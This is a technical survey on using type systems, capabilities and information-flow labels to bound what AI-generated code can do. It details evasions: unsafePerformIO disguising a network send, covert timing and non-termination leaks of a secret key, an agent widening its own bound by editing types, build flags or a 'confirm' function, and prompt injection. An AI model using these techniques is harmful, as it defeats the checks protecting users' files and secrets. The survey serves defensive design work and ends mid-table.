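The negative result matters little for generated code. A checker for unhandled effects looks for operations without a handler, but the two harmful lines in the notes program perform no operations, so a program can pass the check and still empty the user's files. A host program would need a checker that lists every ordinary side-effecting function the generated code can reach.

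### OxCaml's local handlers

The trading firm Jane Street develops OxCaml, an extended version of OCaml that it uses in production. OxCaml has a library, `Handled_effect`, in which code can perform an operation only if it has received the handler as an argument. In this style, the notes program looks roughly like this:

```
let summarize (h : Files.Handler.t @ local) =
  let text = Files.perform h (Load "notes.txt") in
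  Files.perform h (Save ("summary.txt", shorten text))
```

The annotation `@ local` is a *mode*, which restricts how a program may use a value. A local value can't outlive the call that received it. Jane Street's *fun with algebraic effects hardcaml* explains why handlers need this, using a program that tries to keep one:

```
let saved = Files.run (fun h -> h) in
Files.perform saved (Load "notes.txt")
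```

By the second line, `Files.run` would have finished, leaving no handler to answer the request. The compiler prevents this by rejecting the first line, which tries to return a local handler. Wrapping the handler in a function and storing that function for later doesn't work either, because a function that captures a local value must itself be local. The compiler can also check that a program uses each continuation only once, although Jane Street's scheduler example does this check at run time so that it can store continuations.

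OxCaml thus prevents unhandled operations, and a function's type shows which handlers it needs, much as with Bluefin's handles in Haskell. But code can still do I/O without a handler. Jane Street's own examples call `printf` in the middle of a computation with no handler for printing, and `open_out` would compile there too. If the host program also withheld the standard library, OxCaml would be clearly better than plain OCaml for limiting generated code, because the host could give one part of the code a handler for reading files and another part a handler for writing them.

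*Checking out the latest features in OxCaml 5.4.0+ox9* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) lists "safer effects" among the changes in a November release.

### Whether OCaml will get typed effects

As of late 2026, there seems to be no active plan to add effect types to OCaml itself. When version 5.0 came out, some programmers expected effect types to follow and advised others to wait for them. In *What's the status of typed effects?*, a participant who tried to organize the work reports that it didn't win enough support, and knows of no current project apart from OxCaml's modes. The participant thinks typed effects would be much more usable, but says that others disagree and that nobody expects them to be easy to add. One argument against adding them is that programs use effects so heavily that ordinary tests soon expose a missing handler. That may well be true of honest mistakes, but such tests don't help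 against code that avoids the handlers.

Recent releases have improved other parts of the language. The June announcement of version 5.5.0 (OCaml, 2026) highlights functions that take modules as arguments. A host program could use these to pass generated code a module of file operations, but it would still have to withhold `open_out` separately.

### Effect libraries for TypeScript and Python

Most model-written code is in languages more common than OCaml, and some of these have effect libraries too. The largest may be Effect, for TypeScript. Scognamiglio, in *This Week in Effect*, reports that it has more than 50 million downloads a week, though automated builds presumably account for many of them.

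Effect's types do record something. A computation has the type `Effect<A, E, R>`, where `A` is its result, `E` the errors it may produce and `R` the services it needs. If the notes program uses a file service, that service appears in `R`, and the host program can supply a real one or a simulation. But TypeScript's ordinary functions can still have any side effect, and the library lets programmers wrap them:

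```
const tidy: Effect.Effect<void> =
  Effect.sync(() => fs.writeFileSync("notes.txt", ""))
```

This type lists no errors and no services, yet running `tidy` empties the notes. With Haskell's effectful library, the equivalent code would need `IOE` in its list of effects unless it used an unsafe function, because Haskell already gives file writes an `IO` type. In TypeScript, writing a file is an ordinary function call with no type marking it as an effect, so the TypeScript library has no such type to use for tracking it.

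Python has the same gap, since a script under Wang's handlers can still call the built-in `open`. Running untrusted code in either language would therefore still require an operating-system sandbox around the whole process.

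## Who sets the bound: checking generated code against a fixed type

An effect type that the compiler infers or the model writes describes a program's effects but doesn't limit them. Unless it is checked against a fixed type, the bad version of the notes program compiles in Koka without an error, because its own type lists `net`.

An effect type limits generated code only if the host program checks the code against a type the model had no part in choosing. The host program must also fix the definitions the code may use, because the meaning of the type depends on them. In the Haskell version, `RIO ()` rules out network access only as long as the RIO module exports no function that sends data. If the model could add such a function, code that sends data could also have the type `RIO ()`.

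### The loop in ELBA

ELBA, the Haskell library that Zhou and colleagues built, makes a request to a model look like an ordinary function call:

```
agent :: Defs -> Prompt -> t
```

`Defs` lists the types and functions that the generated code may use, and `t` is whatever type the surrounding program expects. For the notes task, a host program could contain:

```
task :: RIO ()
task = agent rioDefs "Write a shorter version of notes.txt to summary.txt"
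```

When the program reaches this call, ELBA goes through these steps:

1. It sends the model the prompt, the available definitions and the expected type, `RIO ()`.
2. The model returns a program, and ELBA type-checks it against `RIO ()`.
3. If the check fails, ELBA sends the type error back and the model tries again. The expected type stays the same.
4. If the check succeeds, a Haskell interpreter runs the program, and its result becomes the result of the call.

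ELBA retries only after type errors. No tool has run at that point, so there is nothing to undo. If the model keeps failing, ELBA stops with a runtime error.

The model is instructed to write exactly one Haskell expression. This helps because an expression, unlike a whole file, can't contain import lines or compiler options. The model may use Haskell's standard Prelude, which includes `writeFile`. This is safe because `writeFile` returns an IO action, which doesn't fit the type `RIO ()`.

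The programmer doesn't always have to write the expected type. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the program sorts the results of several `agent` calls by year. Haskell infers from the sorting function that each call must return a date, and ELBA passes this type to the model. Inference is safe here because it starts from trusted code, but it can still produce a bound that is much too loose. If the call to `agent` is the last line of an ordinary `main :: IO ()`, Haskell infers `IO ()` and the generated program can do anything, so a programmer who wants a limit should write the type explicitly.

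### When generated code calls the model again

`agent` returns a complete program, so it doesn't by itself let a model look at one result before deciding on the next step. ELBA supports this by letting generated code call the model again, through a function named `subagent`. For the notes task, the model might return:

```
do text <- rioReadFile "notes.txt"
   let short = subagent "Shorten this text." text :: String
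   rioWriteFile "summary.txt" short
```

ELBA runs the same loop for the inner call, with `String` as the expected type. The inner program can't read or write any file, even though the outer one can. If notes.txt contains a prompt injection, the inner model may return a misleading summary, but it can't overwrite anything itself.

The outer program could also give the inner call the type `RIO String`, which allows the same effects as the outer program, but it can't allow the inner call any others. The inner call is part of the outer program, so the outer program's type limits it too. If the second line were `short <- subagent "Shorten this text." text :: IO String`, the compiler would reject the whole outer program before the inner call took place, just as it rejects a direct call to `send`.

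The definitions need the same protection. `agent` takes them as an argument, so generated code that could call it directly might pass a longer list, perhaps including the module that contains `UnsafeRIO`. `subagent` has no such argument, so the inner model gets the same functions as the outer one. It is given only the two strings passed to it and has no access to the outer program's variables.

The types leave out one side effect. The call above has the type `String`, yet `subagent` has to contact a model, usually over the network, so the text of the notes goes to the company that runs the model. The user may well have agreed to that, but the type doesn't guarantee that confidential data stays on the machine.

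### The soundness theorem

Zhou and colleagues prove that adding `agent` to a language doesn't weaken what its types guarantee. They call the original language L and the extended one L_agent. A *trace* is the sequence of tool calls with observable side effects that a program makes in one execution, and traces(e) is the set of all traces that program e can produce. A *type system property* for a type t is a statement P about such sets that holds for every program of that type:

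```
for every e in L:   if  ⊢ e : t   then  P(traces(e))
```

For `RIO ()`, P could be "no trace contains a call to `send`". The theorem is that every type system property for L is also a type system property for L_agent. So if no ordinary program of type `RIO ()` can call `send`, no program of that type can call it by asking a model for code either.

The proof turns any program e in L_agent into an ordinary program in L with the same type and the same traces. P holds for the ordinary program, so it must hold for e. To build the ordinary program, the proof replaces each call to `agent` with a function written in L. Each call has an expected type t and a limit n on how deeply further calls may nest inside it, and the replacement function, here called `a`, depends on both:

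```
a(0, t)    =  Nothing
a(n+1, t)  =  eval(g')   if g has type t
              Nothing    otherwise
```

Here g is the program the model returns, and g' is g after the proof has replaced its `agent` calls. `eval` is a function in L that type-checks and runs code, and `Nothing` means the call failed.

The remaining step is to show that the replacement leaves the traces unchanged, by induction on n. At depth 0, the original call and its replacement both return `Nothing`. At depth n+1, both get the same g from the model. If g has the wrong type, both return `Nothing`. If it has the right type, every call inside it has depth at most n, so by the induction hypothesis, replacing those calls doesn't change the traces either.

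The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The property really holds for every well-typed program in L, given the definitions that the host program supplies. An escape hatch, or a tool with an undeclared effect, breaks the guarantee before any model is involved.
- The whole application is written in L, including the code around the model and the retry logic.
- Nested calls have a maximum depth.
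- The model always returns the same program for the same request. Real models don't, but Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to the properties they study, and suggest storing the replies where it does.
- Only tool calls count as side effects. The request to the model isn't in the trace, and neither is the time or memory that the program uses.

The theorem only transfers guarantees that L already has to L_agent. The proof doesn't depend on Haskell's separation of pure code from effects, so it would work equally well for OCaml if OCaml had a suitable `eval`. But OCaml's type `unit -> unit` doesn't stop a program from emptying notes.txt, so there would be no guarantee about files to transfer.

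### LACUNA: the variables in scope are the permissions

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, use a similar loop in Scala 3 but set the bound differently. They treat each request to the model as a *typed hole*, a gap in a program where the type of the missing code is known. For the notes task, the hole could be:

```
def summarize(notes: Reader^, summary: Writer^): Unit =
  agent("write a shorter version of the notes to the summary")
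```

`Reader` and `Writer` are types written for this task, and `^` marks their values as capabilities that the compiler tracks. When the program reaches the hole, LACUNA gives the model the expected type, the surrounding source code and a list of the variables in scope. It then inserts the model's code into the hole and compiles the result with the same Scala compiler options as the original program.

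The expected type here is `Unit`, meaning no useful result, and doesn't mention files. The variables in scope set the limit. The generated code can use `notes` and `summary`, but it can't call a `send` function that requires a network capability, because no variable in scope holds one. The type still prevents the code from keeping a capability for later. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model may use a capability called `io` to read a file and return the text, but the compiler rejects code that returns a function with `io` inside it. These checks require Scala's experimental capture checking and a safe mode that blocks the main ways to bypass it.

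A nested call in LACUNA can use everything its parent could, plus the variables that the parent's code has introduced. These variables don't give it more power, because the parent could only build their values from capabilities it already had.

The disadvantage is that the programmer can grant permissions without noticing. In ELBA, the host program lists the available definitions, but in LACUNA, a variable with access to the whole disk becomes a permission just by being in scope at the hole. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler enforces a tight scope but can't determine what the scope should be. For a sub-agent, they suggest putting the call in a separate top-level function, so that the sub-agent can access only that function's arguments and the program's top-level definitions.

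In a long session, generated code can also define a new function with the same name and type as an existing one, and later calls to the model will use the new version. Zhao and colleagues present this as a way for agents to improve their own skills. But a model could replace a function named `confirm` with one that always returns true. The new function has no extra capabilities, but any later code that looks up `confirm` by name would save files without asking anyone, much like the `yes` handler described earlier. Functions that enforce a policy should therefore be in code that the session can't redefine.

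### AILANG: the code declares, the runtime grants

AILANG is a functional language for AI-written code, and AILANG (2026), the project's README, credits AI agents with writing the language itself. Each function must declare its effects after an exclamation mark. With the labels and functions from AILANG's *Effect System*, the bad version of the notes program would be:

```
export func main() -> () ! {FS, Net} {
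  let text = readFile("notes.txt");
  writeFile("summary.txt", shorten(text));
  let reply = httpPost(address, text);
  ()
}
```

If the signature listed only `FS`, the compiler would reject the call to `httpPost`. But the model writes the signature, so it can add `Net`. The actual limit is in the command that runs the program:

```
ailang run --caps FS --entry main notes.ail
```

This grants access only to files, so AILANG refuses the network request. The declaration shows the user what access the program needs, but the program gets only the access that the `--caps` option grants.

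Edmondson (2026), in *Programming Languages for AI, not Humans*, describes a signature without `Net` as proof that the AI can't access the network. Such a signature does keep the code under it off the network, but it only limits the model if someone else wrote the signature or controls which effects are granted. The same applies to `IO @limit=3`, another feature in the talk, which allows a function to print at most three times, because a model that can set the limit can also raise it.

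The grant has a similar weakness if an agent runs the command itself, because the agent can then choose `--caps ALL`. The error message for a missing capability includes the option that would grant it. This helps a programmer, but an agent trying to get its program to run is likely to add the option.

An experimental AILANG package, *policy* (2026), moves this decision into a file that an operator writes and fixes when deploying the system. Before a program runs, the package checks that every effect its main function declares is on the operator's list. An empty list allows no effects. A misspelled setting causes an error rather than being silently ignored. The package also rejects any main function with an open effect row, because the row's variable could stand for any effects. This is stricter than Koka's check in `run-task`, which could accept such a function by setting the variable to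 the empty row. Other settings limit the folder and network hosts the program can use, the number of operations and the running time, and the runtime enforces these limits during the run.

### An agent that can edit the bound

In all these designs, the model writes a piece of code and the host program provides the rest. But a coding agent often has write access to the whole repository, including the expected types, the trusted modules and the build settings.

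Suppose such an agent has to fix a failing build, and the error is that `run-task` doesn't allow `net`. The quickest fix is to add `net` to the type of `run-task`. The agent doesn't need to be malicious to do this, since programmers often change a type to match their code. Several other small edits would also remove the limit:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Add `net` to the row in `run-task` | The bad version compiles |
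| Export `UnsafeRIO` from the RIO module | Generated code can turn any IO action into an RIO action |
| Make `pathOK` accept every path | The types stay the same, but the program can read and overwrite any file |
| Remove GHC's Safe option from the build settings | Generated code can use `unsafePerformIO` |
| Change `--caps FS` to `--caps ALL` in a script | AILANG grants every effect |

The soundness theorem doesn't protect against these edits because it concerns a fixed program, with the expected types and definitions already in place, and the edits produce a different program. LACUNA's guarantees likewise assume that the host program is trusted.

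The host program therefore has to keep its own copy of these files where the agent can't write. The host can take the task's code from the agent's folder, combine it with its own signatures, trusted modules and compiler options, and build the result in a separate process. The agent can have a readable copy of everything so it can run the check and fix its errors, but only the host program's build should determine whether the code runs. Because the agent now supplies whole files instead of single expressions, the host program also has to check the files' import lines and any compiler options they set.

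Types can't protect these files, so the operating system or a sandbox has to. NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) describes one example, a product called NemoClaw. It locks the file restrictions when it creates the sandbox, keeps the agent's configuration in a folder that can't be changed, and verifies it with a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents). NVIDIA says that even an agent controlled by a prompt injection can't relax its own policy. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the design is also right for signatures and build settings.

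Sometimes the bound has to change, for instance when a user asks for a feature that needs the network. A person can then approve the new signature. This should be much easier than reviewing the code, because the change may be a single word, such as `net`. Edmondson similarly recommends sending every decision about third-party packages to a human.

AILANG World (2026), a related project that AI agents are building, divides the work this way. The agents write and review the code, while one person sets standards and budgets and gives approvals. The software that runs the agents is in another repository, and a project rule forbids the agents from modifying it while working in this one. The rule is reliable only if the agents' accounts can't write to that repository.

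A program that passes the check can still change the bound for the next one. `fsys` covers every file, so a notes program running under an account that can edit the source code of `run-task` can add `net` to that function's type without exceeding its own bound. The host program can prevent this by running generated code under an account that can't edit that code, or by setting a bound that covers only summary.txt.

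## How finely a type can describe an effect

The third premise of the argument for effect types is that a type can express the bound someone wants, which is true of only some bounds. Koka's `fsys` label, for example, can't express a bound that covers only summary.txt. The table lists five bounds on all or part of the notes program and whether a type can express each one.

| Bound | Can a list of labels express it? | What to add | What remains for run time |
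|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects | Yes, with an empty row | Nothing | Limits on time and memory |
| Files but no network | Yes | Nothing | Nothing, but the program can use any file |
| Only this folder | No | A capability for the folder | Checking each file name |
| Only this file, and only after approval | The file yes, the approval no | A type for approved text | The person's answer |
| Any file, but nothing read from a secret one may leave | No | A wrapper around secret data, or labels on the data | With a wrapper, which files are secret; with labels, every check |

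Koka's rows already handle the first two bounds, as the types of `shorten` and `run-task` showed.

A single file is easier to describe than a folder. The host program can declare its own effects for the two files in the notes task:

```
effect notes   { read-notes() : string }
effect summary { write-summary(text : string) : () }
```

Neither operation takes a file name, so a program with the row `<notes,summary>` can't request the user's login key or overwrite notes.txt. The trusted handler contains the two names. This works only if the host program can specify the files in advance. If the task is to summarize whatever is in a folder, the generated program has to choose file names while it runs, and a label can't depend on a value that doesn't exist until then.

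### Capabilities for folders

For folders, Zhou and colleagues use a type called `Path` in ELBA. A `Path` is a capability for one location and everything below it. With it, the notes program is:

```
summarize :: Path -> RIO ()
summarize dir = do
  text <- readRIO (dir // "notes.txt")
  writeRIO (dir // "summary.txt") (shorten text)
```

ELBA's restricted monad is also called `RIO`, but it is not the module from GHC's guide. The host program gives generated code its first `Path`, which points to a root folder. Generated code can't make a `Path` from a string, so `readRIO "/etc/passwd"` is a type error. It can only narrow a `Path` it already has, using the `//` operator.

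The expression `dir // "../private"` type-checks because its right-hand side is an ordinary string. When the program runs, `//` works out which location the result refers to, following any symbolic links (files that redirect to another location), and rejects it if it is outside `dir`. No compiler could do this in advance, because someone could later replace `drafts` with a link that puts `drafts/notes.txt` outside the folder. For the same reason, the check could go out of date before the program opens the file, unless `readRIO` repeats it.

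All folders have the same type, `Path`, so the argument the host program passes determines which folder a program of type `Path -> RIO ()` can use. A `Path` permits both reading and writing. To keep the program from overwriting notes.txt, the host program would need separate types for reading and writing, like `Reader` and `Writer` in the LACUNA example.

Because a `Path` is an ordinary value, a program can hand out part of its own access. It could ask a sub-agent for a function of type `Path -> RIO ()` and apply it to one subfolder, which would confine the sub-agent's code to that subfolder. Zhou and colleagues point out that an operating-system sandbox, by contrast, confines a whole process to a fixed set of folders. They add that a capability can stand for something other than a folder, such as all the files on one branch of a Git repository.

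### Types that prove where a value came from

ELBA's bibliography task needs a bound on data. The `BibIO` type stops a model from writing to the file directly, but the model could still make up an entry and pass it to the permitted function. Zhou and colleagues prevent this with another abstract type, `Trusted`. Slightly simplified, the two functions that matter are:

```
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
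appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

A DOI is a paper's permanent identifier, and DBLP is a database of computer science publications. The constructor of `Trusted` is private to the library, so generated code can get a `Trusted Bib` only by fetching it from DBLP. An entry that the code invents has the type `Bib`, which `appendToBibFile` doesn't accept. The type guarantees that the entry came from DBLP, but not that it is for the right paper.

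The same technique can express approval. For the notes task, a host program could offer:

```
confirm :: String -> RIO (Maybe Approved)
save    :: Approved -> RIO ()
```

`confirm` shows a person the text and returns an `Approved` value only if the person agrees. `save` writes the text inside that value to summary.txt. A program that skips `confirm` doesn't type-check, and neither does one that shows the person one text and saves another. This is stricter than an order rule in Tan and colleagues' language ETAS, which checks only that the confirmation comes before the save.

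The program can pass the same `Approved` value to `save` twice, perhaps after the user has edited the file in between. A linear type would prevent this, because a program must use a value of that type exactly once. Zhou and colleagues mention one-time authorizations of this kind as a possible extension of ELBA.

### Capture sets in Scala 3

When a Haskell function captures a `Path`, its type doesn't show which one, so a function of type `String -> RIO ()` might write to the project folder or to a backup disk. Scala 3 types can record this difference. Odersky and colleagues use this feature in TACIT, a server that compiles and runs Scala code written by agents.

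Suppose `f` is a capability for one file. This function writes a string to it:

```
(s: String) => f.write(s)
```

The function's type is `String ->{f} Unit`. It takes a string, returns no useful value, and may use `f`. The part in braces is the capture set. Scala has three forms of arrow:

```
String -> Unit        may use no capabilities
String ->{f} Unit     may use f
String => Unit        may use any capability
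```

Capture sets list particular variables rather than kinds of effects, as Koka's rows do. If the notes program has the capabilities `notes` and `summary`, a function that writes to one has a different type from a function that writes to the other. In Koka, both functions would have the effect `fsys`. Like a row, a capture set is an upper limit, and the compiler infers it. Capture sets also apply to data. An object that writes log messages to the file `out` has the type `Logger^{out}`, so a program can't hide a capability by putting it inside an object.

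Capture sets also keep a capability from outliving its purpose. In TACIT, code gets access to a folder through this function, slightly simplified:

```
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)(block: FileSystem^ => T): T
```

The function creates a capability for the folder `root`, passes it to `block`, and cancels it when the block ends. As in LACUNA, `^` marks a tracked capability. Generated code might try to keep the access for later:

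```
val later = requestFileSystem("/project") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()
}
```

The inner function has the type `() ->{fs} String`. `requestFileSystem` returns a value of type `T`, so `T` would have to be that type. But `T` belongs to the code outside the block, where `fs` doesn't exist, so it can't refer to `fs`, and the compiler rejects the program. The type of Koka's `run` keeps a mutable cell from escaping in the same way. Storing the function in an outside variable or in a list fails too, because the type of the variable or list would also have to refer to `fs`. In Odersky and colleagues' benchmark, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from such a block. The compiler rejected the code because each handle's type included the block's capability.

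As with `Path`, the library checks at run time that each file is inside the folder. But in TACIT's interface, the generated code also supplies the `root` argument. Developers who want a fixed folder should have the host program make this call and pass the generated code only `fs`, or change the library to refuse other roots.

### How two permitted effects add up to a leak

A file handle can't leave its block, but the text that the program read through it can, because a string contains no capabilities. Suppose the user wants a grammar server to check the notes. The bound now has to allow reading files and contacting that server. Here are two Koka programs that fit it:

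```
fun good()
  val text = read-text-file(path("notes.txt"))
  send("grammar.example", text)

fun bad()
  val text = read-text-file(path("login-key"))
  send("grammar.example", text)
```

Both have the row `<exn,fsys,net>`. The bound permits each call in `bad`, but together the calls send the user's private key to the server. A list of labels shows which effects a program may have, but not what data they carry. A list of approved servers wouldn't help, since this server is on it. Odersky and colleagues make the same point about sandboxes. In their example, an agent reads a private file and then calls a hosted model, and any reasonable sandbox would allow both actions.

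Forbidding the program to read the key would fix this example, but some jobs need secret data. A user might want a summary of confidential contracts in a local file, from a program that also uses the server for other documents. The bound should then be that nothing secret affects what leaves the machine. Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, call the general policy *non-interference*, which means that public results must not depend on secret inputs. As a formula, with `out(p, s)` for everything that a program sends out when its public input is `p` and its secret input is `s`:

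```
out(p, s1) = out(p, s2)      for every p, s1 and s2
```

The condition compares two runs, so a list of the effects in one run can't express it. Searching outgoing messages for the secret doesn't work either, because a program can reveal something about a key without sending any part of it. For example, it could send "yes" if the key starts with the letter a and "no" otherwise.

### A wrapper that accepts only pure functions

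TACIT enforces this bound with a wrapper called `Classified`. Reading a file in a folder that the user has marked as secret produces a `Classified[String]` instead of a string, and agents can work on its contents only through functions such as `map`:

```
class Classified[T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The plain arrow in `T -> U` means that `f` may not use any capabilities. If notes.txt is secret, the notes program becomes:

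```
val text  = readClassified("notes.txt")
val short = text.map(t => shorten(t))
writeClassified("summary.txt", short)
```

This type-checks because `shorten` is pure. If the second line were `text.map(t => send(address, t))`, the function passed to `map` would need a network capability, so its type would be `String ->{net} Unit` and the compiler would reject it. The program that sends "yes" or "no" fails too, because the comparison with the letter a has to happen inside `map`, where `send` is unavailable. Generated code can't open a new connection there either, since requesting network or file access requires a capability. Odersky and colleagues report compiler errors from real runs in which agents tried to print a GitHub key inside `map` and to write secret text to a file.

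The result of `map` is also classified, so everything the program computes from the secret stays in the wrapper. If the agent prints such a value, it receives only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)", while the user's terminal shows the contents. So the agent can't act on what it finds. For example, it can count the words in the notes, but it can't learn the count or do something different if the count is large.

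A language model can still work on secret text. TACIT's `chat` function sends classified text to a trusted local model and returns a classified reply. In LACUNA, Zhao and colleagues go further and let the function inside `map` prompt a local model to write code after seeing the secret. The compiler checks that this code is pure too. As with ELBA's `subagent`, the types don't show where the text goes, so someone has to make sure the trusted model really is local.

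Generated code can transform a `Classified` value but can't look at it. `Trusted` nearly reverses this by letting code look at an entry but not transform it. If `Trusted` had a `map` function, a model could change the year in an entry from DBLP and still have a `Trusted Bib`. LIO's general wrapper for labeled data has no `map` function for the same reason, according to Stefan and colleagues.

### Labels on the data

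LIO is a Haskell library that tracks secrets while the program runs. A program in the `LIO` monad has a *current label*, which covers everything it has read so far. There are two main rules:

```
read from a source labeled s:    current  becomes  current ⊔ s
write to a place labeled t:      allowed only if  current ⊑ t
```

The symbol ⊑ means "can flow to", and `a ⊔ b` is the least restrictive label to which both `a` and `b` can flow. In the simplest case, there are two labels, and public data can flow to secret places but not the reverse. Here is a program that reads both files:

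| Action | Current label afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read notes.txt (public) | Public | Allowed |
| Send the notes to the server (public) | Public | Allowed |
| Read login-key (secret) | Secret | Allowed |
| Send "yes" to the server (public) | Secret | Run-time error |

The last line fails whatever the message is, so LIO also catches messages that merely depend on the secret. But once the program has read the key, it can't send anything to the server, even the notes it read earlier. LIO's `toLabeled` function eases this restriction by running part of a program separately. That part can read secrets without raising the current label of the rest, and its result comes back in a wrapper that raises the label when opened.

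Labels can be much more detailed than "public" and "secret". In ELBA, Zhou and colleagues use LIO with labels that have a secrecy part and an integrity part. The secrecy part is a logical formula over the people or groups who must consent before anyone sees the data. Data with the formula S1 can flow to a place with the formula S2 only if S2 implies S1. Suppose customer A's data has the formula A and a report for customer B has the formula B. B doesn't imply A, so the data can't go into the report. This enforces the rule about two customers that a sandbox couldn't express. A program that has read both customers' data has the formula A ∧ B and can't write to either customer's report.

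The integrity part records which sources may have influenced the data. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a program fetches a web page from phony.com and then tries to write to a place that accepts only data with the user's integrity, and LIO stops it with an error. This limits what a prompt injection can do, because a program that has read an untrusted page can no longer take actions that require trusted input.

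LIO's types guarantee much less in advance than `Classified` does. An `LIO` type guarantees that generated code can't avoid the checks, because the library keeps the constructor private, as with RIO, but the program may still fail those checks when it runs. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) describes the monad as "a purely dynamic execution monitor". Stefan and colleagues chose this design because static analysis works poorly when new users and new kinds of data appear while the program runs. The drawback, as with other run-time checks, is that an error can occur halfway through a job.

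### Whether Haskell has capabilities

Odersky and colleagues argue that Scala 3 is the only production-ready language whose types track capabilities. They write that "Haskell lacks native object capabilities" and that programmers would have to encode them, probably with linear types or *indexed monads*, whose types record how a computation changes the state.

ELBA shows that a basic encoding is much simpler than this. `Path` is an ordinary type with a private constructor and needs neither of those features. Haskell also has an advantage for wrappers like `Classified`, because its plain function type already excludes side effects.

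Haskell's disadvantage is that a function's type doesn't show which `Path` values the function contains. The type of `evalRIO`, which runs an ELBA file program, also doesn't prevent the program from returning a `Path` that other code could use later. Haskell can limit lifetimes, as Bluefin does with a tag on each handle, but the tags appear in every signature. The claim about Haskell is true of the language itself, but it matters less for generated code that should use only one folder, because `Path` is enough there. For a long session in which access changes from step to step, Scala's capture sets are probably better.

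### What finer types cost

Anyone can understand a signature with the row `<exn,fsys>` after a minute's explanation. Finer bounds take more work to write and review. TACIT's reusable library is about 1,000 lines of Scala. The interfaces for two customer-service domains, airlines and retail, added a few hundred lines each, although Odersky and colleagues note that the interfaces are about as long as the tool descriptions they replace. Data labels can also grow with the data. Stefan and colleagues describe a system for reviewing conference papers in which the label on a reviewer's screen has one clause for every paper's reviews. A mistake in one clause would be easy to overlook and could expose a review to someone with a conflict of interest.

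Finer types also reject more good programs. One agent using TACIT wrote a function that printed the first few lines of a file. The compiler rejected it because the agent had declared the parameter as `FileEntry`, which allows no capabilities, instead of `FileEntry^`. The program was harmless and the correction is one character, but it requires another request to the model. Retrying doesn't help when the policy is too strict, as when LIO stops a program from sending public notes because the program has also read a secret.

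Zhou and colleagues argue that a strict check is still useful as a filter, even when it rejects legitimate work. Programs that pass can run without approval, so a person needs to review only the rest. This is a good argument as long as the check rejects only a small share of programs. If it rejects half the programs, people will again have to answer frequent approval prompts.

The coarsest type that excludes the harm therefore seems best. The notes task needs only two operations without file names. `Classified` is worth the trouble when a program must read secrets and can also communicate with the outside world. If it doesn't need to do both, removing one of the effects is simpler and safer.

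### What the types leave out

None of these types limits how much time or memory a program uses. Every computation uses both, so a label for them would not exclude any program. A useful type would have to include an amount. Zhou and colleagues suggest types with resource bounds as future work. Zhao and colleagues leave termination, time and memory to limits that the user sets, including a maximum depth for nested calls to the model. They note that a limit set too low can stop a long but legitimate task.

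Time is also a way to leak information. A *covert channel* is a flow of information through a mechanism not meant to carry it, in the definition that *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) takes from Butler Lampson's work of 1973. Some covert channels need help from code that already has access to the secret, and a model that writes the function inside `map` can provide that help:

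```
secret.map(key => if key.startsWith("a") then slow() else 0)
```

If `slow` is a long but pure computation, this type-checks. The agent never sees the result, but it can notice how long the call took. One call reveals one fact about the key, and enough calls could reveal all of it. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge this and leave timing and termination out of their guarantees.

The same gap exists in stronger systems such as seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel whose information-flow proofs cover leaks through stored data but not through timing. *Slot Games for Detecting Timing Leaks of Programs* (Dimovski, 2013) explains that timing leaks are hard to prevent because they can depend on low-level details of the machine. Researchers have extended some type systems to detect these leaks, but those systems require a program to take the same total time whatever the secret is.

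A program can also leak a fact by not finishing. Stefan and colleagues give an example of a program that reads a confidential review and loops forever if the review matches a guess. LIO and many similar systems permit this leak. *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022) explains that a typical analysis can't tell whether a loop that depends on a secret will end, so it must either reject harmless loops or allow harmful ones. A time limit stops the endless loop, but the timeout itself reveals that the guess was right. LIO offers a better defense in its *clearance*, an upper limit on the current label. If a program's clearance is below the review's label, the program can't read the review and so can't leak it. Koka's `total` would also help. If `map` accepted only total functions, they would always finish and never throw exceptions, though their running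 time could still depend on the secret.

An exception can carry far more than one fact, because a function inside `map` could throw one with the whole key in its message. Even an exception without a message can leak. In an example from Stefan and colleagues, a program sets a public variable to true, runs a separate computation on a secret, and then sets the variable to false. If the computation throws an exception when the secret is true, the program skips the last step, and the public variable ends up equal to the secret. LIO prevents this by having `toLabeled` catch every exception and return it inside the wrapper, so the next line always runs. According to *IFC Inside* (2015), LIO's original treatment of exceptions handled clearance incorrectly, and errors such as division by zero always reached the trusted code, so an attacker could crash it. A simpler design later replaced this treatment.

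TACIT has a similar remedy. Odersky and colleagues considered it impractical to forbid exceptions, since even dividing by zero can throw one. TACIT instead turns a thrown exception into an ordinary failure value, which the program can keep inside `Classified`. The compiler also forbids exceptions that contain capabilities, which closes another way for a capability to escape a `requestFileSystem` block. The remedy is only partial because it uses Scala's standard `Try`, which doesn't catch fatal errors such as running out of memory. Unless TACIT handles those errors separately, a function might still leak a fact by crashing the program on purpose.

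Hiding exceptions also makes honest mistakes harder to find. If a function inside `map` fails, TACIT removes the error message and stack trace, so the program appears to have succeeded but the user receives nothing. In one set of tests, the instructions therefore told the model never to throw an exception there and to return a message such as "No matching transaction" instead.

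## Escape hatches and foreign calls

Restricted monads, effect rows and capture sets limit what generated code can do only if the types are accurate. In Haskell, OCaml, Koka and Scala, escape hatches and calls into other languages can make those types inaccurate.

### Features that make a type false

An *escape hatch* is a language feature that lets code do what its type says it doesn't do. The best known is Haskell's `unsafePerformIO`, which has the type `IO a -> a`. It runs an action and returns the result as an ordinary value, so `IO` disappears from the type. A model could use it like this:

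```
shorten :: String -> String
shorten text = unsafePerformIO (do send address text
                                   pure (firstSentences text))
```

This version has the same type as the honest one, so a notes program that calls it still has the type `RIO ()`.

Escape hatches also undermine ordinary reasoning about code. *Safe Haskell* (Terei, Mazières and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a function `f` that uses `unsafePerformIO` to add the current time to its argument. In Haskell, `let x = f 3 in x + x` and `f 3 + f 3` should always be equal. But the first expression reads the clock once, so its result is always even, while the second can read the clock twice and give an odd number.

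These are the main escape hatches in the four languages:

| Language | Feature | What it lets code do |
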